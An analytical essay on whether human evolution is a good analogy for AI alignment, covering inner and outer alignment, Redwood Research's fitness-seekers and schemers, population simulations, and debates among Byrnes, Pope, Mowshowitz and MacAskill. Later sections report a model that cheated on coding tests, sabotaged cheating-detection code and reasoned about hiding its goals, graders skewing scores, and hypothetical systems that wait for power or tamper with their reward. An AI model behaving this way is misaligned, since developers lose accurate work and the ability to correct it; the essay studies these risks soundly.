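If only the spread of genes counts, evolution cannot have an outer alignment problem, because there is no designer whose wishes could differ from the criterion. When people want something other than to spread their alleles, that is then an inner alignment failure, whether it leads them to use contraception, adopt a child or not donate sperm. But a segregation distorter that kills embryos is not a failure, because its relative frequency rises.

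The distorter becomes the clearest failure if we judge it by what the imaginary designer wanted, which was mice that survive and reproduce. Selection favoured an allele that got into more sperm, and embryos died as a result. This is an outer failure because the selection criterion was wrong, as it is when developers train an assistant on users' approval and get flattery.

People look better aligned with the designer in place, since they want to stay alive and most of them want children. Their goals may match her wishes better than they match the criterion that shaped them. But inner alignment compares a system's goals with that criterion, which is the same with or without a designer, so adding her cannot improve people's inner alignment.

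In one version of the DNA-replacement treatment discussed earlier, the grandchildren would inherit none of the parents' variants. Parents who accept it for their child do badly by the selection criterion, but a designer who wanted healthy people with families would be pleased. AI developers could be lucky in the same way. An assistant trained on users' approval might come to care about helping users instead. Its failure to adopt the training objective (an inner failure) would then cancel out the developers' failure to choose an objective that matched what they wanted (an outer failure).

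Human motives therefore count as a partial inner success only so far as the designer's wishes and the criterion agree. They agree across most of the human genome, because both copies of a gene are equally likely to be inherited. Whichever unit we choose, parental love is then a partial inner success, and stopping at two children when one could raise four is a partial inner failure. Changing the unit reclassifies only a few unusual cases in humans, but it matters much more for mice with the t haplotype.

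Choosing the organism as the unit does not settle what the designer wants, because "survive and reproduce" is not exact enough. Carriers of the gene for greedy hunting, described earlier, always leave 10% more offspring than other wolves, but the population shrinks as the gene spreads. If the designer wants each wolf to do as well as it can given what the other wolves do, the gene is consistent with that goal. If the designer wants there to be many wolves, the gene's spread is an outer failure that ends in extinction.

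Choosing the gene as the unit also doesn't rule out a designer. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition will expose AI systems to natural selection and make them selfish. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich respond with the example of domestication, in which people decide which animals breed. Domestication meets Lewontin's three conditions, and one can describe the alleles it spreads as selfish replicators in Dawkins's technical sense. But if breeders select for docility, the animals carrying those alleles will be docile.

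Domestication can also have an outer alignment problem. Someone who wants gentle dogs but breeds from whichever puppies stay quiet when strangers visit may end up with timid ones. Breeding still selects among alleles, as evolution in the wild does, but the breeder has a goal that the selection criterion can fail to match. Evolution in the wild has no outer alignment problem because it has no designer, whether the unit is the gene or the organism. AI training is more like breeding in this respect.

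Boudry and Friederich also note that AI developers borrow improvements from each other's systems and can replace large parts of a design at once, while natural selection works mostly on small changes that parents pass to offspring. They still agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

Peralice's *The Evolution Argument Sucks* suggests that humans are more inner-aligned than outer-aligned with evolution, because many of them want descendants like themselves. Some of what they do instead, such as watching short videos for hours, serves no goal they would acknowledge. Under the usual definitions, however, this gap between goals and behavior is neither an inner nor an outer alignment failure. A woman who wants a large family but wastes her evenings has a goal close to evolution's criterion and fails to act on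 it. Still, Peralice is right that having fewer children doesn't always show that a person has a different goal.

### A designer who sets up the brain's rewards

All of these comparisons treat evolution as the training process, which Byrnes thinks is the wrong match. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) instead compares the human genome to the code that programmers write, a person's learning over a lifetime to training, and an adult to the trained system. Evolution then corresponds, at most, to an automated search over settings for that code, such as the layout of the network.

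The training criterion in this comparison is reward, the signals in the brain that make a person or animal more likely to repeat what it has just done. Genes influence what triggers these signals, and the signals then shape behaviour through learning. David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated this in 1991 with creatures that had to find food and avoid carnivores. Each creature had one network that chose its movements and another that rated how well things were going. It learned by adjusting the first network to get better ratings, while its genes fixed the rating network. A creature whose ratings were highest near carnivores would therefore get better at running towards them. Good rating networks appeared only after many generations of selection.

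One version of this comparison puts the genes in the developers' place. Genes contain no knowledge of the situations a brain will meet, yet they build the brain, much as people might one day build AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. This version treats all of an animal's genes as a single designer, which is a good approximation when inheritance is fair. It fails for a mouse with the t haplotype, and for a fetus whose maternal and paternal alleles benefit from different levels of appetite. Genes also have no intentions for a reward system to match.

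Byrnes avoids both difficulties by inventing a designer, a demigod called Ev. About 100,000 years ago, Ev sets out to make humans with high inclusive genetic fitness. She gives them a brain that can learn and a set of innate drives, including pain so that they avoid injury and a liking for sweet food so that they eat it. She tries the design out on groups of people in Africa, adjusts it, and leaves. Byrnes assumes no significant evolution happens before Ev returns in 2025, so the design is still the same.

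But the people have changed a great deal. Some care intensely about their tattoos or about where Jupiter is in the sky. They eat ice cream and satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. Some have even altered what Ev gave them, taking Ozempic because they dislike being hungry or taking hormones because they do not want to conceive. In the test environment, Ev's humans came close to maximising their fitness, although none of them had fitness as a goal. Byrnes argues that the lack of this goal mattered much more once people could transform their surroundings.

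In this comparison, choosing a unit means deciding what Ev, the fictional designer of humans, wanted. Sotala pointed out to Byrnes that inclusive fitness is a relative measure, so its average across the species is fixed and Ev cannot raise it for everyone. Byrnes therefore assumes she wants each person's fitness to be close to the highest they could achieve if everyone else stayed the same. He calls it a "very stupid" question whether Ev would mind people replacing their DNA with XNA, because she is fictional. A designer who cared about DNA and one who cared about any inherited variant would have built the same ancient humans. Either designer would be surprised by modern humans, just as AI programmers may be surprised by their own creations.

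This improves on the usual comparison because readers can accept that Ev would be surprised without first choosing a unit. However, the surprise could be welcome. Ev would be delighted by today's eight billion people if she wanted a large human population, but dismayed by South Korea's low birth rate if she wanted each person to have as many descendants as possible. The story is therefore a warning only if it specifies what the designer wanted. This is less of a problem for AI, because developers can say at least roughly what they want.

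Byrnes also adapts the two alignment terms to this comparison. In *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of an online introduction to AI safety last revised in January 2026, outer alignment means that the innate drives, or an AI's reward function, reward what the designer intended. Inner alignment means that the value the system learns to place on a plan matches the reward the plan would actually bring. Byrnes warns readers that the terms come from the older comparison and that their details differ between the two. The same behaviour can end up in a different category:

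| Behaviour | If evolution is the training process | If learning within a lifetime is the training process |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoying a sweetener without calories | Inner failure: selection favoured reproduction, but the person wants sweetness | Outer failure: Ev wanted people to be nourished, but the drive rewards sweetness |
| Having sex with contraception | Inner failure: selection favoured reproduction, but the person wants sex | Outer failure: Ev wanted offspring, but the drive rewards sex |
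| Never wanting to try cocaine | No failure | Inner failure: the drug would bring a large reward, but the person does not value it |

Sweeteners and contraception are the standard examples of inner misalignment, but in Byrnes's comparison they are examples of a badly chosen reward. Someone who cites them as evidence about AI has to decide which process resembles training before saying which problem they illustrate. The cocaine case is unusual because the inner failure is good for both the person and Ev. Byrnes uses it to show that people do not generally pursue reward for its own sake, although cultures seem to drift towards things that trigger people's drives more directly, from ice cream to social media.

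### Whether evolution trained anything like a brain

Peralice has a related objection to treating evolution as training. Evolution produces a phenotype, the set of traits that a genome tends to give its carriers, whereas training produces one particular AI. To make people who wanted above all to spread their genes, evolution would have needed a genome that led to this abstract goal in every carrier, however they grew up. Peralice thinks no genome could do this. Yet some people can hold the goal, such as the man who read Hamilton and planned his life around inclusive fitness. If so, the difficulty lies in specifying a goal through genes, which AI developers do not have to do.

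Genes can shape the brain's connections only indirectly, because the genome is too small to specify each one. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA letters, each one of four, so it can hold at most about 6 billion bits of information. A brain has about 86 billion neurons with around 1,000 connections each, or 86 trillion connections. That is about one bit for every 14,000 connections, even if the genome specified nothing else. Gradient descent, by contrast, can adjust each parameter of a network directly. Peralice concludes that human evolution would be a fair guide only if developers chose an AI's architecture and a few general settings and then hoped for the right goals to emerge.

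This is a good reason not to infer from human evolution how hard it is to give an AI a goal, but the human case is still relevant. A genome can make a goal likely without spelling it out. Human genes contain no description of a child, yet parents in very different cultures come to love their children. Being able to adjust every parameter also helps less than it might seem if nobody knows which settings correspond to the goal they want. Gradient descent finds settings that score well, and settings that correspond to many different goals may score equally well.

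A commenter under peralice's post prefers a comparison close to Byrnes's, between AI training and the way people learn values from the brain's reward circuitry. The commenter thinks these mechanisms are more alike, because both brains and language models contain networks that start out partly random, learn from predictions and rewards, and learn from a lot of language.

### What plays the gene's part in AI

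Ordinary training changes a single network, not a population, so nothing in it has a relative frequency as a gene does. For the comparison with genes to work, something else must gain or lose influence during training. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a candidate in 2025. Their behavioral selection model treats an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are parts of its computation that influence what it does. Examples would be a desire for high scores and a habit of agreeing with the user.

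Suppose developers reward a coding assistant whenever its program passes a set of tests. Training then strengthens the patterns that steered the assistant towards passing, and these have more influence on the next program. Developers may also choose between finished versions of the assistant, which adds another round of selection. In this model, a pattern's fitness is the influence it ends up having on the AI's behaviour in deployment as a result of the actions it led to in training. The pattern gains influence rather than copies, so it is a replicator only in a loose sense.

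The model identifies three kinds of motivation that could all do about as well as possible in training:

- A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something that leads almost directly to selection, such as reward.
- A schemer wants something that selection would make possible, such as power long after training, and seeks selection as a means to it.
- A kludge is a mixture of drives that each happened to lead to selection in training, such as wanting to pass tests and wanting users to be pleased.

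Three men might each have six children for different reasons. One has read Hamilton and wants to maximise his inclusive fitness, another is a king who needs heirs to keep his dynasty in power, and the third likes sex and loves children. Though their families are the same size, they would respond differently to new options. The reader of Hamilton would rush to donate to a sperm bank, the king might adopt a capable general as his heir, and the third man would probably do neither. Similarly, AI systems that behave identically in training could behave differently in deployment, which is why Mallen and Shlegeris want to distinguish their motives.

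The model largely leaves out changes that come from an AI reflecting on its own goals or picking up goals from other AI systems, and these may matter more than selection. Some writers have compared segregation distorters to parts of a network that might resist the changes training makes to them and so worsen the network's performance.

### Systems that pursue their own selection

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) divides fitness-seekers according to what exactly they want. The most familiar kind wants a high reward on the current episode, which is a set of actions that share a reward. A narrower kind cares only about the return on its current action. At step t, this is

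Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at that step and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An influence-seeker wants to keep shaping what the AI does in deployment, and would give up reward if that helped it to stay there.

The difference between an action and an episode is a lot like the difference between a gene and an organism. Suppose an AI takes two steps, with the discount factor γ set to 0.5. If it does the first step properly, it gets no reward for that step and 10 for the next. If it takes a shortcut, it gets 3 and then 5. The first action's return is 5 without the shortcut and 5.5 with it, so a system that maximizes only the return on each action takes the shortcut, even though the total reward falls from 10 to 8. A distorter gene likewise gains at the expense of the organism.

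Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of an episode. If they don't discount it, every action in the episode has the same return, so reinforcing each action only for its own return still favors actions that work together. Fair inheritance has the same effect on genes, because it gives each gene copy in an organism the same chance of being passed on.

Redwood Research thinks fitness-seekers are plausible because a single simple goal would serve them well in every training situation. A schemer has to reason that being selected will help it later, and since training never requires that extra step, this reasoning might fade. Redwood Research adds that fitness-seekers are far from certain to appear.

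Evolution mostly gave humans a patchwork of drives that served as proxies for fitness, partly because our ancestors didn't know about selection and its feedback was slow. These reasons apply less well to a language model, which may have read a great deal about how developers train AI before it receives its first reward, and can then be rewarded thousands of times. Human evolution is therefore weaker evidence against AI systems that pursue reward itself than it might seem.

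According to the argument from evolution, AI systems may not pursue what training selects them for. Fitness-seekers are also a counterexample, since a reward-seeker does pursue it, or something very close. By the usual definitions, such a system is nearly a success of inner alignment. It could still be a disaster for developers who wanted good programs, because a system that wants only reward would tamper with its own score if it could. A man who cared only about spreading his genes would match the selection criterion just as closely, and he might father hundreds of children without wanting to meet any of them.

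### Beliefs and AI instances as units

Selection can also act on a population of AI systems, because developers copy successful models, build new ones from them and abandon others. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) treats beliefs as genes and models as the organisms that carry them. Every belief has a test signal, which is how good it makes a model look to evaluators, and a true value, which is how much good it does in the world. Models that score well on a test are more likely to become parents of the next generation, while true value has no effect on which ones do.

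Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it looks good on the test but does harm. If a belief's test signal and true value are unrelated, a quarter of all beliefs start out deceptive. In the simplest simulation, selection raised that share to about 35% on average. When the two were perfectly correlated, no beliefs were deceptive before or after selection. The gap between the test and what the evaluators care about is a problem of outer alignment. Unlike a distorter, which spreads at the expense of its carrier's other beliefs, a deceptive belief spreads by raising its carrier's score.

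Another simulation drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. Only 10% of the beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, yet about 32% were deceptive at the end. Eicher finds this troubling, but comparing the two figures probably exaggerates the effect of selection. The 32% includes every belief that looks good and does harm, and some beliefs from the neutral cluster would have fit that description from the start.

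Gradually improving the evaluators' ability to tell good beliefs from bad ones cut the deceptive share by about 4 percentage points, and combining this with mutations and regularly updated tests cut it by about 9. These results come from a very simplified world in which beliefs are separate items with fixed values, so the directions of the effects are more informative than their sizes.

In most of these simulations, a child model inherits all of its parent's beliefs together, which weakens the case for treating the belief as the unit. Developers can copy a model exactly, so its whole "genotype", unlike Socrates's, can last as long as any of its parts. Mutation changes this somewhat by swapping individual beliefs. Eicher suggests that poorly scoring beliefs can then spread alongside high-scoring ones, as an allele may spread because it is near a useful one on the same chromosome.

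Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, count AI instances instead. An instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard model, so a large model counts as several. Instances in the same lineage inherit the same policy, which is the probability that an instance does something to help humans rather than using all its resources to replicate. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes about three months to a year. An instance therefore corresponds to an organism, and its policy to a gene.

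Helping costs an instance a fraction c of the resources that it could have spent on replication. Humans may reward instances with extra resources, worth a fraction B of what an instance normally produces. They reward a helpful instance with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. With r = 2s − 1, selection favours lineages that always help if humans target their rewards better than chance and

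rB ≥ c

Lo and Zhao note that this resembles Hamilton's rule, with r standing for the accuracy of human targeting instead of relatedness. If c is 0.2 and B is 0.5, r must be at least 0.4, so humans must reward the right instances at least 70% of the time. It is not enough for helpful AI to make humanity richer and so better able to support AI in general, because unhelpful lineages would share that benefit without giving anything up. In the same way, foxes with ordinary paws could use a path flattened by foxes with broader paws.

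Some helping can survive even without rewards, because all the instances in a lineage may fail together and need humans to restore them. Suppose such a failure happens in 2% of generations, humans restore only helpful instances, and no lineage can restore itself. With c still at 0.2, selection favours a helping rate of 10% (0.02/0.2). Helping becomes less useful to a lineage as it gets better at restoring itself, and selection no longer favours any helping once the lineage's own capacity to restore its instances reaches about a tenth of what humans provide.

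Lo and Zhao call an instance aligned if it helps humans, whatever its motives. An instance that cares about people and one that helps only to be restored will leave the same number of offspring if they behave the same way.

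## What human evolution can show about AI systems

An AI that helps people only so that they will restore it after a failure might behave very differently once it could restore itself. How much we can learn about this danger from human evolution depends on the conclusion we want to draw.

The weakest conclusion is that a system selected for one thing can end up pursuing another. A stronger one is that it usually will, and the strongest is that the difference will be catastrophic once the system is powerful.

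### How strong a conclusion the human case supports

In the comments under *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala separates two arguments that people often confuse. The weak argument is that a drive that evolved because it helped people reproduce keeps operating after it stops helping, so an AI trained to pursue X in one setting may not pursue X in another. The strong argument is that human behaviour now has nothing to do with what evolution selected for, so we should expect an AI to depart from its training until its behaviour is practically unrecognisable. Sotala accepts the weak argument and rejects the strong one.

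A commenter replied that the weak argument is enough to justify the worry. Some drives come with the behaviour built in, as with blinking, while others, such as curiosity or the fear of death, leave people to work out what to do. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, but people eventually learned to make vaccines and wiped out smallpox without acquiring any new drive. Sotala answered that people from an ancient society would have understood this and might have cheered, because humans have always hated disease. Developers would generally be pleased if an AI's drives carried over to new situations like that.

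They would be pleased only if they liked the drives to begin with. The same commenter describes an AI that wants only tiny metal squiggles. While people can switch it off, it makes them happy so that it can keep making squiggles. Once they can't, it no longer has a reason to make them happy. The squiggle drive was behind the good behaviour from the start.

Sotala even takes the human case as weak evidence for optimism. Selection favoured people who cared about their offspring, and most people still do. When they choose something else, they do so because selection also gave them many other desires, whereas developers could train an AI only for human values. But as the squiggle example shows, training rewards what a system does, so developers can't be sure they have trained it for human values rather than for something that produces the same behaviour.

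Another commenter, under Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, set out four claims about a learning algorithm whose reward function is X:

1. The trained model will not necessarily want X.
2. The trained model cannot possibly want X.
3. If developers make no special effort to align the model, the probability that it will catastrophically fail to achieve X at all is some number, which the commenter left blank.
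4. If the model wants Y, which is not X but correlates with it, the model will still end up doing a lot of X.

The commenter thinks humans show that claim 1 is true, since even people who know what inclusive fitness is rarely donate eggs or sperm. Humans also show that claim 2 is false, because among billions of people somebody almost certainly wants to maximise it. For claim 3, the commenter refuses to give one number for all algorithms, but guesses about 50% for the kind they expect developers to use for AGI and thinks Soares might say 90%. Neither figure comes from evolution, which the commenter considers too unlike AI training to help. Claim 4 may hold for some pairs of X and Y but fails badly for others, especially when a system is powerful enough to create situations in which X and Y diverge.

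The modest conclusion holds whether one chooses the gene or the organism, because one example is enough to support it. A man who has a vasectomy at 25 so that he can travel gives up both offspring and the spread of his alleles.

The claim that selected systems usually depart from their selection criterion also holds for people on both the gene and organism readings, though the gap is larger on the gene reading. Almost nobody wants to raise the relative frequency of an allele, but most people want their children and relatives to thrive, which is close to inclusive fitness, though not the same. Neither reading gives the claim enough support to serve as a forecast about AI, because all eight billion people share an evolutionary history and have nearly identical genomes, which makes them closer to one trial than to eight billion separate ones.

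Neither reading supports the boldest conclusion. If the criterion is relative frequency, humanity as a whole cannot fail, because the shares of a gene's alleles always add up to 100%. If the criterion is the survival and reproduction of organisms, humanity could fail, and South Korea's birth rate suggests how that might begin, but with 8.3 billion people alive, humanity has not failed yet.

A commenter under Cannell's essay argued that the danger is already visible, because evolution has "completely lost control" of what happens to human genes. People may one day edit their genes to get whatever traits they like, or upload their minds. The commenter would be extremely concerned about an AI that had outgrown its developers' control and was considering similar steps. Whether losing control is a catastrophe depends on whether the original goal was to preserve genes or to produce healthy organisms.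 Replacing a child's gene variants would eliminate those inherited from the parents, but it could still satisfy a designer who wanted healthy organisms.

| Conclusion | If the criterion is the spread of genes | If the criterion is the reproduction of organisms |
|---|---|---|
| A selected system can have other goals | Survives | Survives |
| It usually will | True of people by a wide margin, but only one case | True of people by a smaller margin, but only one case |
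| The difference will be catastrophic once the system is powerful | No support: humanity's shares cannot fall | No support so far: the population has grown enormously |

### Pope's case that human evolution was a special process

Some critics think even the one case of human evolution is irrelevant to AI. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, compares the speed of learning in brains with the speed of evolution. If a brain makes two small updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one update to the genome. Most animals lose nearly everything their brains have learned when they die, but humans pass some of it on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 reaches the next generation, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

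On this account, human abilities rose sharply because culture began to preserve what brains learned, almost all of which had previously been lost. Pope argues that AI development has no waste on that scale, because developers put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than training millions of small ones and deleting each in turn. There is therefore no billionfold waste whose removal could suddenly make AI more capable. Pope still thinks very fast progress is possible, for instance if AI systems take over AI research, but says that evolution provides no evidence about how it would go.

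Pope's separate argument about goals is that each person's brain learns from scratch, so an ancient forager and a modern office worker are more like two models trained on different data. It is no surprise that they want different things. People often treat our ancestors' surroundings as the training environment and the modern world as the place where evolution deployed us, but nobody alive today was trained on the savannah. *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (Pope 2022) and the later essay both treat the learning a person does over a lifetime as a better comparison than evolution.

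Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replies in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that Pope's point should not reassure anyone. If a system's goals depend on the details of its data and training conditions, developers who keep training new models on new data with new methods should expect new goals as well. This is a good argument against feeling reassured, but it does not defend the usual comparison, in which one trained system carries its old goals into a new environment.

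Mowshowitz also thinks Pope's title is wrong. He argues that if human abilities had grown gradually over millions of years, and people had turned out to pursue their genetic fitness deliberately, everyone would have become more optimistic about AI, so the opposite outcome must be at least slightly bad news. Pope replied that the world Mowshowitz imagines is close to impossible. Given how evolution works, he said, people were bound to turn out roughly as they did, whether or not AI systems will do anything similar.

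A sum shows how both can be partly right. Suppose somebody who has not yet looked at humans gives a 60% chance that trained AI systems will usually depart from their criterion, and would lower this to 30% on learning that humans pursue genetic fitness. Suppose also that this person is already 95% sure that humans do not. The average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is, has to equal the starting estimate:

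0.95x + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.6

The estimate after learning that humans do not pursue fitness, x, is therefore about 62%. The human case is evidence, as Mowshowitz says, but it changes the estimate by less than two percentage points. If this person had thought the human outcome had a 50% chance, x would be 90%.

The usual explanations of why selection builds proxies make it look predictable that animals would not pursue fitness itself. The better those explanations are, the less the human case shows about AI systems that can understand their training criterion from the start.

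Pope's account of culture is less secure. One critic pointed out that animals do pass on some of what they learn. Young animals imitate their parents, and in two areas of the monkey brain about 10% of neurons respond similarly when a monkey moves its hand and when it watches another do so. If passing on learned skills was so valuable and monkeys already had some of the ability to do it, it is odd that no earlier species made full use of it. Perhaps a discovery such as symbolic language made the difference by starting a new evolutionary process among ideas. Others replied that imitation alone can't transmit much general knowledge of the world, which would explain why monkeys have no engineering.

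Nobody knows enough about this period to settle the matter. Pope said that evolution is irrelevant to forecasts if we understand why human abilities took off and if that mechanism has no counterpart in AI. Doubt about the first condition weakens his conclusion, but it doesn't supply a mechanism that would support the pessimists. The critic was sceptical of strong conclusions from human evolution in either direction.

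### Developers can choose, watch and correct

In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, the philosopher William MacAskill accepted that evolution illustrates how training doesn't automatically produce the intended result. But he thought it a bad guide to how hard alignment is, because AI developers are trying to make systems that behave well in unfamiliar situations, whereas evolution did not select for creatures that would maximise their fitness in unfamiliar surroundings. Developers can test a system in a great many environments, including ones designed to trip it up, and can partly look inside it. They can also train it not to want power or copies of itself, whereas evolution strongly favoured wanting something of the kind.

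A defender of the book replied that MacAskill had misunderstood the structure of the argument. On this reading, Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution only to show that the link between training and the preferences it produces is complicated, even within one training run. They then add the premises that some complications are hard to detect, some are hard to fix, and some will appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs. MacAskill's points about testing AIs and looking inside them challenge the added premises rather than the comparison with evolution.

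Another reader doubted that the book distinguishes so carefully between one training run and the whole process of building an AI. But if the defender is right, the prediction of catastrophe rests on claims about what developers will be unable to detect or fix. Human evolution can't support those claims, because while humans evolved, nobody was looking for problems or trying to fix them.

One can accept MacAskill's objection and still worry a good deal about AI. In a comment under *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he describes the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high, giving 1% to 40% as an example range. He favours pursuing many safety measures at once, including ways to slow AI development.

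*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes comparing gradient descent to breeding instead of wild evolution, because a breeder chooses what to select for. The breeder may choose badly and end up with timid dogs, but can then notice the mistake and change the criterion, which never happens in the wild.

Natural selection has a different advantage, since it automatically corrects departures from reproduction. As a commenter under Cannell's essay observes, engineers who want something else, such as an honest system, get no such automatic correction. They have to notice dishonesty themselves, and a system that only looks honest on their tests will pass.

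How well a correction works also depends on its speed. Mowshowitz notes that reproduction once constrained culture fairly tightly. Monastic communities, for example, had few or no children of their own, which limited their size. Now that culture changes much faster than generations turn over, far more people live in cultures with very few births. Developers can retrain a model in days or weeks, so they are in a much better position than natural selection, unless the systems they are correcting change even faster.

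Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, go further and argue that people mostly do get what they train for. The three founded Mechanize, a company that makes training environments for AI. Like peralice, they stress that evolution can adjust only the genome, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network. They compare evolution to training an algorithm that then trains a network, a process one would expect to produce surprises. They think a child's upbringing is the closer parallel to training. Someone who grows up where everybody thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably come to think so too.

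The example supports them on what people come to believe, but it is weaker evidence about how people act. Nearly all children grow up among adults who condemn cheating, and many still cheat in an exam when the teacher leaves the room. Adults teach them that cheating is wrong but also reward them for high marks. A language model is in a similar position if it learns from text that condemns cheating and then gets a reward whenever its program passes a set of tests, however it passes them.

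### Direct evidence from trained systems

Barnett and colleagues also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on stories instead of data. The book's online supplement does list six kinds of misbehaviour by real AI systems, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users, and presents them as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are rare and distinctly human. This dispute doesn't affect the modest conclusion, because if developers don't want a chatbot to flatter people and it does, it has departed from their wishes whether flattery is human or alien. The dispute matters more for the claim that a powerful AI's preferences would almost certainly be incompatible with ours.

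The two sides also disagree about what a chatbot's good behaviour shows. Yudkowsky and Soares say that its friendliness reveals little, since developers trained it until it acted friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that, by this reasoning, a coworker who brings in cookies might be planning to poison everyone. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because nobody rewarded the coworker thousands of times for bringing cookies. But they are right that it should be possible for evidence to count against a theory, and if friendliness can't, the theory's defenders ought to say what could.

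*The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes the more general objection that evolution is now obsolete as evidence about AI. For comparison, the fact that most wars have fewer than a million casualties is a reasonable starting point for guessing about the next war. But it would be absurd to estimate casualties in the Ukraine war that way, because even poor reports from that war are better evidence than the average of other wars. Peralice thinks that in 2005 a broad comparison with evolution may have been a sensible part of a forecast about AI, but that it no longer is because researchers can now train AI systems and see what they do.

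The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, says he keeps returning to human evolution because it is the only example of an outer optimisation process producing an inner general intelligence. That reason is much weaker now that AI systems do a wide range of demanding intellectual work and researchers can study how training shaped them.

One of the most informative studies is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers taught a language model some ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program stop early and report success before the tests had run. They then trained the model with rewards on real coding tasks from Anthropic that they knew allowed such cheating.

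The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its answers involved private reasoning about hiding those goals. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own.

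The cheating is an outer alignment failure, since the tests rewarded something the developers did not want. The sabotage goes further, because the developers did not want it and training did not reward it. The study therefore directly supports the modest conclusion. It is weak evidence of how often this would happen, since MacDiarmid and colleagues taught the model to cheat and chose tasks where cheating was easy.

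In a variation on the experiment that is even more relevant to the argument from evolution, MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The two versions of the model earned their rewards in the same way but developed very different dispositions, so a training criterion does not by itself determine what a system will be like. A commenter under peralice's post says that this was always the real argument, and that evolution was only one piece of evidence for it. A low loss shows that a network has found some way to score well, but not which way, so its behaviour in new situations remains uncertain until somebody studies it.

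Even consideration for others can keep a model from doing its task properly. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* describes an Anthropic report in which models graded transcripts. The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time when told that a negative grade would get a transcript's author punished, but only 3% of the time when told that a positive grade would. An accurate grader would have ignored the punishment. Many people would sympathise with the models, but a developer who needed accurate grades would not have got them.

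None of these results depends on whether evolution selected genes or organisms. In the experiments, researchers can write down the training criterion, ask the developers what they wanted, and compare both with what the system did. A commenter under *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that evolution's lack of goals makes no difference, because gradient descent has no goals either and only optimises.

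Direct evidence cannot yet settle how a system would behave if it were strong enough to defeat its developers. One commenter on the debate about the 2025 book thinks evolution is still the better guide to this question, because humans moved from a life with few options to one in which they could remake their surroundings. Developers might test an AI by giving it power a little at a time, but a disloyal system could wait until it had enough power to win. They might instead trick it into thinking it could take over, but a capable system may see through the trick.

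Barnett and colleagues expect the change to be gradual enough for developers to learn from their mistakes. They expect AI systems to pass through a middle stage in which the systems, like Microsoft, are too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but could not conquer the world. They also point out that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company kept finding and fixing problems.

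The experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues partly supports each side. A simple fix, telling the model that cheating was acceptable, removed most of the wider misbehaviour. But ordinary safety training improved the model's behaviour only in conversations, so developers who tested only conversations would have thought the problem was gone.
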